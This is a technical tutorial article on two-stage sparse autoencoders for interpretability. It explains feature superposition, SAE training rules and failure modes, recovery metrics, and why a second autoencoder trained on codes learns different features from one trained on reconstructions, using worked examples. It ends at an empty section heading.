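# Two-stage sparse autoencoders: training a second autoencoder on the codes or reconstructions of a first

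## Sparse autoencoders and how feature recovery is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to break up hard-to-read activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. A two-stage sparse autoencoder adds a second SAE, trained on what the first one produces. Judging what the second stage adds requires knowing how a single SAE works and how to tell whether it finds the right parts.

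### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector or simply an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model used in much SAE research, the list has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in 768-dimensional space.

An entry often does not correspond to one recognisable property of the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

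A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word starts with S". Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength:

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features may be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The experimenter knows the $f_j$ in synthetic data, having chosen them, but nobody knows the full set for a trained language model.

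A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than $n$ features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, in directions that were no longer all perpendicular.

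The price is interference. With directions of length one, a reading along $f_i$ gives

$$f_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(f_i \cdot f_j),$$

which is the true strength plus a share of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Rare features seldom collide, and a nonlinear step can cut off the small false readings that remain. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, illustrate how much the nonlinear step matters with two features stored in a single dimension. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas the error of a decoder with a cut-off at zero vanishes as the features become sparser. They also warn against treating polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition, because perpendicular feature directions that are merely rotated away from the neuron axes produce them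 too.

Recovering the features means inferring from $x$ a much longer list of strengths. There are more unknowns than equations, so the problem is solvable only because we know that most strengths are zero. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as an approximation that takes little compute and scales to billions of examples. They also chose it because a stronger method might extract features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE is built much like one of the network's own layers.

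### Code, reconstruction and the sparsity rules

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, slightly adapted, they compute

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ is the code, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the SAE's approximation of $x$. Each latent is a unit of the SAE with an activation $z_j$, which is entry $j$ of the code, and a decoder direction $d_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The number of latents is the SAE's width, which is usually many times the dimension of $x$. In the simplest case, the function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The residual is $x - \hat{x}$, the part of $x$ that the reconstruction misses.

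Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The squared error measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs its input. On its own it would be useless, since an SAE with more latents than dimensions can copy its input perfectly without finding any structure in it. The L1 penalty, the sum of the activation sizes weighted by $\lambda$, adds to the loss for every active latent. Training could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction, so Bricken and colleagues fix the decoder directions at length one.

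The TopK rule enforces sparsity directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest latent activations on each input, set the rest to zero and drop the sparsity penalty from the loss. The experimenter then chooses the number of active latents instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much content it has.

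Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the $Bk$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, regardless of how many come from each input. On language-model activations, the number of active latents per token then ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch. This threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over a number of batches. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes, an input's code then no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

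### A worked example

Take a space of two dimensions that holds three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose that an SAE has found all three, that its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, and that its biases are zero. An input arrives in which only the third feature is present, at strength 2, along with a small disturbance of $(0.1, 0)$:

$$x = 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0) = (1.3, 1.6)$$

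The encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction in turn and gets $(1.3,\ 1.6,\ 2.06)$. All three numbers are positive although only one feature is there; this is interference. If all three latents stayed on, the decoder would return about $(2.54, 3.25)$, roughly twice the input. TopK with $k = 1$ gives the code $(0, 0, 2.06)$ and the reconstruction

$$\hat{x} = 2.06 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) \approx (1.24, 1.65).$$

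The squared error is 0.0064, against a squared length of 4.25 for the input.

With the same decoder and an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the code with the lowest loss also uses only the third latent, but with a smaller activation. Setting the derivative of the loss $\|x - z_3 d_3\|^2 + \lambda z_3$ with respect to $z_3$ to zero gives $z_3 = d_3 \cdot x - \lambda/2 = 1.86$. The reconstruction has the right direction but is too small, so the squared error rises to 0.0464.

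### How sparse autoencoders fail

That drop from 2.06 to 1.86 is shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of activation sizes caused by a penalty on their magnitude. Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then re-optimising the activation sizes. The sizes tended to grow in SAEs with an L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs.

A dead latent has stopped firing, so it takes up width but contributes nothing. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) use the common criterion that a latent is dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE with a better initialisation and an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reproduce the SAE's reconstruction error.

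Other failures concern what a latent represents. In feature splitting, a property that one latent covers in a narrow SAE is divided among several more specific latents in a wider one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", where a single latent might have covered both.

A composed latent represents a combination of features rather than a single feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one per combination, uses only its "blue square" latent.

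Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent already represents its content. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on the word "short", because the latent for "short" already supplies the "starts with S" direction.

Composition and absorption both preserve the reconstruction with fewer active latents, so the training objective rewards them. Neither requires overlapping feature directions. Chanin and colleagues built a toy data set of four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on it. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could fire only in the presence of another, absorption appeared in the latents for that pair but not in the other two.

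### Measures of reconstruction and recovery

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations survives in the reconstructions:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. Some papers, including one by Lawson and colleagues, instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus the explained variance. Papers usually also report L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Reconstruction gets easier as more latents fire, so explained variance means little without L0.

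Neither number refers to the features. Where these are known, the simplest test looks up, for every feature, the decoder direction closest to it. The mean maximum cosine similarity averages the result over all $N$ features:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same per-feature maximum and also count how many features exceed 0.8. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any given feature has a cosine of about 0.35 by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "mean max absolute cosine similarity" for a different quantity, the overlap of the true features with one another, which measures superposition rather than recovery.

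MMCS allows one latent to be the best match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) instead pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine, and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, one latent that points halfway between them, and another latent perpendicular to both. MMCS is 0.71 because the first latent is the best match for both features, while MCC is 0.35 because one feature must be paired with the second latent, where the cosine is 0.

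MCC can overstate feature recovery because it averages over only the smaller of the two sets, latents or features. In the standard setting of *SynthSAEBench*, an SAE has 4,096 latents and there are 16,384 features to find, so it could score a perfect 1 with three quarters of the features missing.

Both scores compare directions only. The F1 score asks whether a latent fires at the right times, by treating it as a detector of a feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

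$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Absorption lowers a latent's recall, and therefore its F1, even when the general latent's direction is perfect. For example, the "starts with S" latent that misses "short" has an F1 of 0.81. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature nearest to it in direction and average over latents, which again leaves out features that no latent represents. F1 has the advantage of also working on language models, if someone can label the property.

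### High explained variance with low recovery

The table uses the colours and shapes example from Leask and colleagues to compare two SAEs, one with a latent per feature and the other with a latent per combination of colour and shape. We assume that the six features have perpendicular directions, that each input contains one colour and one shape, each at strength 1, and that all nine combinations are equally common.

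| | Six latents, one per feature | Nine latents, one per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| MMCS | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Mean F1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The "blue square" latent points halfway between "blue" and "square", so its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. Every input it fires on is blue, but it fires on only a third of the blue inputs. The nine-latent SAE is the better of the two when judged by reconstruction and sparsity, yet it has not recovered any features. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent.

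Rare features also produce a gap between explained variance and feature recovery. If there are 100 perpendicular features of equal strength, and ten of them fire on 10% of inputs while the other ninety fire on 0.1%, the ten common features account for about 91% of the variance. An SAE that finds only those ten therefore explains about 91% of the variance but recovers a tenth of the features. Korznikov and colleagues observed something close to this in synthetic data with a long tail of rare features. Three of the four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

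A trained SAE may therefore have merged some features, missed others and underestimated the strength of those it found, even when its reconstructions look good. It produces a code and a reconstruction for each input. A second SAE can be trained on either, and the question is what it can learn from each.

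## Training a second autoencoder on codes or on reconstructions

Both kinds of two-stage SAE start with a trained first SAE. The experimenter freezes its weights, runs it on a large set of activations and saves either the codes or the reconstructions. The second SAE then trains on these vectors in the usual way, learning to reconstruct each one from a new sparse code.

Freezing the first stage keeps the second stage's training data fixed, but it also prevents the first stage from learning from the second. If the first stage has merged two features, it will not separate them to help the second. *Deep Sparse Coding for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2019), a paper on separating a household's electricity use by appliance, points out the same lack of feedback from later layers to earlier ones when dictionaries are trained one layer at a time.

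Two related designs train the second SAE on something other than codes or reconstructions. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) trains SAEs in sequence, each on the residual left by the previous ones, and *SAE++* (2026) trains its second level on the decoder directions of the first.

### Training on codes

Let $D_1$ be the first-stage decoder matrix, with $n$ rows (the activation dimension) and $m_1$ columns (the first-stage width). The code $z$ has $m_1$ entries. Suppose the first stage takes 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small and has 24,576 latents and an L0 of 50. The second stage then receives vectors with 24,576 entries, of which about 50 are positive and the other 99.8% are zero.

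The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the frozen first stage on the activations and store each code. The non-zero entries and their positions are enough.
2. Remove the latents that never fire, and rescale the others if their sizes differ widely.
3. Choose the width $m_2$ and the L0 of the second stage.
4. Train the second stage to reproduce the codes.
5. Multiply its output by $D_1$ to return to activation space.

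Without rescaling, the second stage computes

$$u = \sigma\big(E_2(z - b_2) + c_2\big), \qquad \hat{z} = D_2\,u + b_2,$$

and training minimises $\|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2$ under an L1 penalty or a TopK rule on $u$. Here $E_2$ and $D_2$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, $b_2$ and $c_2$ are biases, and $u$ is the second-stage code. Passing $\hat{z}$ through the first-stage decoder, whose bias is $b_1$, gives

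$$\tilde{x} = D_1\hat{z} + b_1 = D_1 D_2\,u + (D_1 b_2 + b_1).$$

When second-stage latent $k$ is active, it therefore adds column $k$ of $D_1 D_2$ to the result. This column is $\sum_j (D_2)_{jk}\, d_j$, a weighted sum of first-stage decoder directions. Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, use the same product for images and call it the effective dictionary. They call its columns molecules because each combines several first-level atoms. In their illustration, simple strokes combine into larger pieces, and the pieces combine into a handwritten 6.

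Second-stage decoder columns that all have length one in code space can have different lengths in activation space. In the earlier example with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a second-stage latent with the decoder column $(0, 0.71, 0.71)$ adds $(0.42, 1.27)$ in activation space, a vector of length 1.34. Changing the sign of the column's last entry gives $(-0.42, 0.14)$, which has a length of only 0.45. Comparing the strengths of second-stage latents therefore requires first multiplying each activation by the length of its column in $D_1 D_2$. Cosine-based scores such as MMCS do not need this correction.

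Training a second SAE on the codes of a first changes which directions training finds and on which inputs the latents fire, even though the two decoders multiply into a single matrix $D_1 D_2$. A single SAE of width $m_2$ could in principle have exactly the same decoder directions. The two encoders don't collapse into one because a ReLU or TopK step separates them. Purely linear levels do collapse into one equivalent level, according to *Majorization Minimization Technique for Optimally Solving Deep Dictionary Learning* (2019). In *Greedy Deep Dictionary Learning*, Tariyal, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) argue that the learning process in their own two-level method is nonlinear, so a single dictionary of the same final size would not give the same results.

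### Training on reconstructions

Here the experimenter stores $\hat{x}$ instead of $z$. The second SAE has the same form, but its input and output are back in the original $n$ dimensions:

$$v = \sigma\big(E_2(\hat{x} - b_2) + c_2\big), \qquad \tilde{x} = D_2\,v + b_2.$$

Training minimises $\|\hat{x} - \tilde{x}\|_2^2$ under the same sparsity rules. $D_2$ now has $n$ rows, so its columns are already directions in activation space and the last step of the code-trained procedure is unnecessary. The second stage can use the same training program and settings as the first. Its input looks like an ordinary activation, with nearly every entry a positive or negative number rather than zero, but each reconstruction is a sum of about 50 directions from a known list, plus a bias.

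The difference in input size matters for cost. The table continues the GPT-2 Small example and gives the second stage 24,576 latents as well.

| | Trained on codes | Trained on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per input | 24,576 | 768 |
| Non-zero entries per input | about 50 | nearly all |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 1.2 billion | 38 million |
| Directions in activation space | columns of $D_1 D_2$ | columns of $D_2$ |

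### Scales and dead latents

A squared error on codes gives most weight to latents that fire often or strongly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" for latents that fire on more than 10% of inputs, while many others fire on far fewer. If one latent fires on 20% of inputs with an activation of 2, and another fires on 0.1% of inputs with an activation of 5, ignoring the first adds 0.8 to the average squared error and ignoring the second adds 0.025. A second stage with limited capacity will therefore learn the common latent first.

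Dividing each latent by its root-mean-square activation over all inputs makes the two latents count equally. The rare latent then has a value of about 32 whenever it fires, so a few inputs can dominate a training batch. Dividing by the typical size of an active value avoids these large values but doesn't correct for how often each latent fires. Either way, the second decoder's output must be multiplied by the scales before the first decoder maps it back to activation space. If $S$ is the diagonal matrix of the scales, the composed decoder is $D_1 S D_2$.

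The scales in $z$ are meaningful only if the first-stage decoder directions have length one, a constraint that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also imposes. Each activation then equals the length of the vector that its latent adds to the reconstruction. Without the constraint, one can multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction before training the second stage.

Common ways of normalising activations suit reconstructions better than codes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) subtracts the mean activation and scales every vector to length one. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, subtracts a learned bias and each vector's own mean before scaling. Centring codes in these ways turns their zeros into small non-zero numbers, so the input is no longer sparse. Dividing all codes by one constant keeps the zeros.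 For a second stage trained on reconstructions, the simplest choice is to reuse the first stage's normalisation constants, so that the errors of both stages are in the same units.

Dead first-stage latents affect only the code-trained design. They add nothing to a reconstruction, but in the code they are always zero. They take up weights in the second stage and cause a division by zero if each latent is normalised by its own scale. In the worst case that Gao and colleagues observed, 90% of latents were dead. If the same share of the 24,576 latents in the example were dead, deleting them would remove 90% of the second-stage weights. Deletion would not restore the capacity wasted in the first stage, so the problem should be fixed during first-stage training. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reinitialises latents every 25,000 training steps if they have not fired in the previous 12,500.

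### Width and L0

A second stage can be narrower or wider than the first, but its width relative to its input depends on whether it is trained on codes or reconstructions. In the GPT-2 Small example, a code-trained stage with 3,072 latents has an eighth as many latents as its input has entries, so it cannot give every first-stage latent a counterpart. A reconstruction-trained stage of the same width has four times as many latents as input dimensions, which is normal for an SAE.

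If the second stage is at least as wide as the first, whether it has to learn new structure depends on its L0. If both stages use TopK with $k = 50$, a second stage trained on codes can assign one latent to each first-stage latent and copy every code exactly, reaching zero error without finding any new structure. If the second stage uses $k = 10$ instead, it can't copy the codes this way. To reproduce all 50 active entries, its ten active decoder columns would need an average of at least five non-zero entries each, so some latents would have to represent groups of first-stage latents.

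A second stage trained on reconstructions with $k = 50$ can also reuse the first-stage decoder directions, since these are enough to build every reconstruction. It copies the first stage exactly only if its encoder can identify the 50 active first-stage latents from the dense vector $\hat{x}$, and interference can make it select the wrong ones.

### Interpreting a second-stage latent

When the second autoencoder is trained on codes, each second-stage latent's column in $D_2$ gives a weight for every first-stage latent it helps to reproduce. A column with large entries for "blue" and "square" therefore suggests a "blue square" latent. Entries can be negative, even though the codes are not. A negative entry reduces an activation that other second-stage latents would otherwise make too large.

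The recipe is only as reliable as the labels on the first-stage latents. In the absorption example from Gemma 2 2B, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". A second-stage latent that relies on it would appear to detect words starting with S but would miss some of them. The inputs that most strongly activate the second-stage latent are therefore worth checking, as well as its direction in $D_1 D_2$. A latent trained on reconstructions has no recipe, so its interpretation rests on its strongest inputs and its decoder direction. Comparing that direction with the columns of $D_1$ can show whether the latent repeats a first-stage latent.

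An experimenter can also test either kind of latent causally by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activation and observing how the output changes. For a latent of an autoencoder trained on codes, that direction is the latent's column of $D_1 D_2$.

### Codes as input, original activations as target

A third design feeds first-stage codes to the second stage but asks it to reproduce the original activation $x$. In the version closest to a code-trained stage, the output still passes through the frozen $D_1$. Write $e = z - \hat{z}$ for the error in the code and $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the first-stage residual. The loss then becomes

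$$\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2^2 = \|r + D_1 e\|_2^2 = \|r\|_2^2 + 2\,r \cdot D_1 e + \|D_1 e\|_2^2,$$

plus any sparsity penalty, where the code-trained stage had $\|e\|_2^2$.

The last term measures an error in the code by its effect on the activation. With the directions $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ from above, overestimating one latent by 1 and underestimating the other by 1 gives a squared error of 2 in the code but only 0.4 in the activation, because the two latents partly substitute for each other. If both errors have the same sign, the squared error in the activation is 3.6. Training on codes penalizes both cases equally. The middle term is also new, and lowers the loss when a change to the code offsets part of the first-stage residual. With $\hat{x}$ as the target, the terms with $r$ would vanish and only the new weighting of code errors would remain.

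The second stage can also have a free decoder that maps $u$ straight to activation space. The whole system is then a single SAE with a two-layer encoder, and nothing in its loss requires the second-stage latents to be combinations of first-stage ones. The post *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* adds more layers on both sides of one sparse layer. Fixing the columns of every decoder matrix at length one reduced the number of dead latents in that architecture.

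Sulam and colleagues give a reason from sparse coding to prefer the original signal as the target. If each layer only approximates the code below it, every layer adds an error, and the bound on the total error grows with depth. The levels also become inconsistent, because the first-level code is no longer exactly what the second dictionary produces. They instead look for the signal closest to the original for which every level's reconstruction is exact. The bound describes a worst case, so it does not show how much a trained SAE loses in practice.

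Claflin (2025), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested a related system on the open language model OpenLLaMA-3B. The first stage was a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents. A second component, $g$, predicted the residual $x - \hat{x}$ from the codes $z$, and the loss compared the complete output $\hat{x} + g(z)$ with $x$. This component had a linear term for each latent and an interaction term for pairs of latents, but no sparse code of its own. When the reconstruction kept only the 250 largest first-stage activations, adding $g$ reduced the error on held-out text by 23.4%.

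Claflin attributes the improvement partly to relationships between features that a linear sum cannot express, but the linear terms supplied 95.5% of the correction. A linear term $Wz$ merges with the first decoder, because $D_1 z + Wz = (D_1 + W)z$. If both parts read the same latents, most of the gain amounts to a better decoder for the existing code and is weak evidence for a second level of features. Training both components together reduced the error by 41.3% relative to a separate SAE. Joint training also changes the first stage, so this figure does not measure what a second stage can extract from a fixed code.

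Claflin then trained another SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the internal values of the interaction term. Setting one of its latents to different values changed the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the two properties did not explain separately ($p = 0.027$). The test covered few latents, and Claflin says it was not exhaustive.

### Stacked autoencoders and hierarchical sparse coding

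Training on codes is much older than the use of SAEs on language models. Kampffmeyer, Løkse and colleagues (2018), in *The Deep Kernelized Autoencoder*, describe the usual way to build a stacked autoencoder, which is to train one autoencoder, fix its encoder, train the next autoencoder on the resulting codes, and finally join the layers. Researchers commonly used the result as the starting weights of a deep network, which they then trained for a task such as classification. This layer-by-layer training is called greedy because each layer is optimised without considering later layers. Tariyal and colleagues explain that training all layers at once was computationally difficult and risked overfitting. In this literature "SAE" often means "stacked autoencoder", and the codes need not be sparse.

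Hierarchical sparse coding stacked dictionaries in a similar way. Bowren's *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (2021) traces it to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work, in which sparse coding of images produced dictionary elements resembling small oriented edges. Karklin and Lewicki then worked on hierarchical versions, and Zeiler and Fergus learned dictionaries with a loss that took all the model's parameters into account. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem to find each input's code, whereas an SAE encoder computes the code in one pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines this difference. Bowren shows that one ReLU layer gives the optimal non-negative code under an L1 penalty if the dictionary directions are perpendicular, a condition that superposition violates.

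The older results carry over to two-stage SAEs only in part. Tariyal and colleagues made only the last layer sparse, so their second dictionary received dense codes. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) requires sparse codes at both levels, which is closer to a code-trained SAE, but its dictionaries describe local image patterns, and those at the second level cover a larger area than those at the first. Kuen, Lim and Lee (2016), in *Self-taught learning of a deep invariant representation for visual tracking*, likewise trained their second autoencoder on first-stage outputs from larger image patches. The first autoencoder learned edge detectors, while the second learned features stable under complicated changes such as rotation out of the image plane. Some of that difference may come from the larger patches, whereas a second SAE that receives the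 code of one token gets no information beyond what the first SAE received.

These systems also had a different measure of success. Kuen and colleagues judged theirs by how well it tracked objects in video. *Population Structure Analysis of an Inbred Population using Quantitative Shape Phenotyping* (2026) stacked autoencoders with 300 and 100 units on depth maps of the optic nerve head and used their outputs to distinguish two populations. Eight of the fifteen most useful units came from the second autoencoder, although the classifier's average area under the curve was only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the second autoencoder's units held some of the useful information, but it doesn't show whether any unit matched a real property of the eye.

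A classifier can be accurate even when the autoencoder hasn't recovered the underlying features, because it can combine any number of latents. In the colours and shapes example from Leask and colleagues, the SAE with nine latents has one for each combination and none for "blue". A classifier that adds up the three latents for blue shapes still identifies every blue input. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the autoencoder recovered features that are irrelevant to the labels. And when a stacked autoencoder only supplies starting weights, later training can change what its units represent.

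Low reconstruction error also doesn't prove that an SAE has recovered the true features. In another synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE reconstructed its inputs well but matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

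## Why codes and reconstructions teach different features

A code-trained and a reconstruction-trained second stage can start from the same first stage and still learn different latents, because their losses penalise the same error differently. Training on codes penalises the size of the code error $e = z - \hat{z}$, while training on reconstructions penalises only the change that $e$ makes in activation space, $D_1 e$.

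### The overlap matrix

The squared error in activation space is

$$\|D_1 e\|_2^2 = e^\top D_1^\top D_1\, e = e^\top G\, e, \qquad G = D_1^\top D_1,$$

whereas the squared error on codes is $e^\top e$. Because decoder directions have length one, entry $G_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the directions of latents $i$ and $j$, and the diagonal entries are all 1. Written out,

$$e^\top G\, e = \sum_i e_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} G_{ij}\, e_i e_j.$$

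The first sum is the loss on codes, and the second depends on how the latents overlap. The formula also applies to a second stage trained on reconstructions, even though that stage never computes a $\hat{z}$. If the first-stage directions span the activation space, any output of the second stage equals $D_1\hat{z} + b_1$ for some $\hat{z}$.

If two latents have directions with a cosine of 0.9, and two inputs each activate a different one at strength 1, the codes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are a squared distance of 2 apart. The squared distance between the reconstructions is only $1 + 1 - 2 \cdot 0.9 = 0.2$, so confusing the two latents produces a tenth as much squared error. Errors of the same sign in the two activations produce more squared error on reconstructions than on codes, as in the earlier example with the directions $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$.

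The two losses would agree if all decoder directions were perpendicular, since $G$ would then be the identity matrix, but this is impossible when an SAE has more latents than its input has dimensions. The GPT-2 Small example has 24,576 latents and 768 dimensions, so $G$ has a rank of at most 768, and at least 23,808 independent directions of code error don't change the reconstruction. This number exaggerates the practical difference, because two codes with 50 active latents each differ in at most 100 entries, and for decoder directions in general position, an error with no effect must involve at least 769 latents. Pairs and small groups of latents with strongly overlapping decoder directions matter more.

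Trained SAEs contain such pairs, but they are a minority. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. The values were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. In some language-model SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and many of these fired on single digits or letters. In SAEs trained on the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours.

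The first stage's L0 also affects how much its decoder directions overlap. In toy data, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found the least overlap when the SAE's L0 equalled the true number of active features. Lower and higher values both mixed correlated features into the same latents. A badly chosen L0 in the first stage should therefore widen the gap between the two second-stage losses.

### Colours and shapes as codes

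The example of three colours and three shapes shows how much the two losses can differ. As in the earlier comparison, the features are perpendicular, all have strength 1, and appear in nine equally common combinations. The first stage has nine composed latents, one per combination, and exactly one fires on each input. The active latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, but dividing all codes by $\sqrt{2}$ makes it 1 without changing the explained variance.

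When the second stage is trained on codes, its training data are then nine perpendicular vectors, each with a single 1 and eight 0s. Their mean has $1/9$ in every entry, so their total variance is $1 - 9/81 = 8/9$. In this example, the second stage has six latents and a bias.

One option is to memorise six combinations, with one latent copying each code exactly. No latent fires on the other three, so the output is the bias. The best bias is the average of those three codes, which leaves a squared error of $2/3$ on each. Averaged over all nine inputs, the error is $2/9$, so the explained variance is $1 - (2/9)/(8/9) = 75\%$.

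The other option is to learn three colours and three shapes. On a blue square, the "blue" and "square" latents fire, but "blue" must also serve for blue circles and blue triangles. The best output is therefore a compromise: $5/9$ on the "blue square" entry, $2/9$ on the four entries that share its colour or its shape, and $-1/9$ on the remaining four. The squared error is

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^2 + 4\left(\tfrac{2}{9}\right)^2 + 4\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{9},$$

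so the explained variance is only 50%.

No other set of six latents can explain more of the codes' variance than memorisation does. The codes vary equally in eight independent directions around their mean, and six decoder columns cover at most six of them, so the maximum is $6/8 = 75\%$. Memorisation is also sparser, with an average of 0.67 active latents instead of two.

The codes also contain no information about which latents share a colour or shape. Swapping the labels of any two first-stage latents leaves the set of codes and their frequencies unchanged, so "blue square" is related to "blue circle" in the same way as to "red circle". Only the decoder directions show that "blue square" and "blue circle" share a colour, and a second stage trained on codes doesn't use those directions.

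### Colours and shapes as reconstructions

The first-stage decoder turns the code for a blue square into the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. Six second-stage latents, one for each colour and each shape, can therefore reproduce all nine reconstructions exactly with two active at a time. If the six latents instead memorise six of the combinations, they explain at most 83% of the variance in the reconstructions, and they reach that maximum when the three missing combinations share a colour or a shape.

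| Second stage | L0 | Explained variance, codes | Explained variance, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six latents for six of the nine combinations | 0.67 | 75% | at most 83% |
| Six latents, one per colour and shape | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Nine latents, one per combination | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The overlap matrix explains the difference in the middle row. On a blue square, the code error is $4/9$ for "blue square", $-2/9$ for each of the four combinations that share one property with it, and $1/9$ for each of the others. In activation space, the blue combinations contribute $4/9 - 2/9 - 2/9 = 0$ along "blue", and the red ones contribute $-2/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 0$ along "red". The same cancellation happens for every colour and shape, so the error doesn't affect the reconstructions, even though it leaves half the variance of the codes unexplained.

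This also means the difference comes from the second stage's target rather than its input. A second stage could read the codes, sum the three "blue" entries to activate a "blue" latent, and do the same for the other features. It would have zero error if its target were the original activation instead of the code.

Training can reach zero error without finding the six features. If the bias equals "red plus circle", four latents are enough: two that replace red with green or blue, and two that replace the circle with a square or a triangle. This solution is exact, and its L0 of 1.33 is lower than that of the six features. It works because every input has exactly one colour and one shape. If some inputs lacked one or the other, an exact solution would need at least six latents.

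### Whether the gain comes from width or stacking

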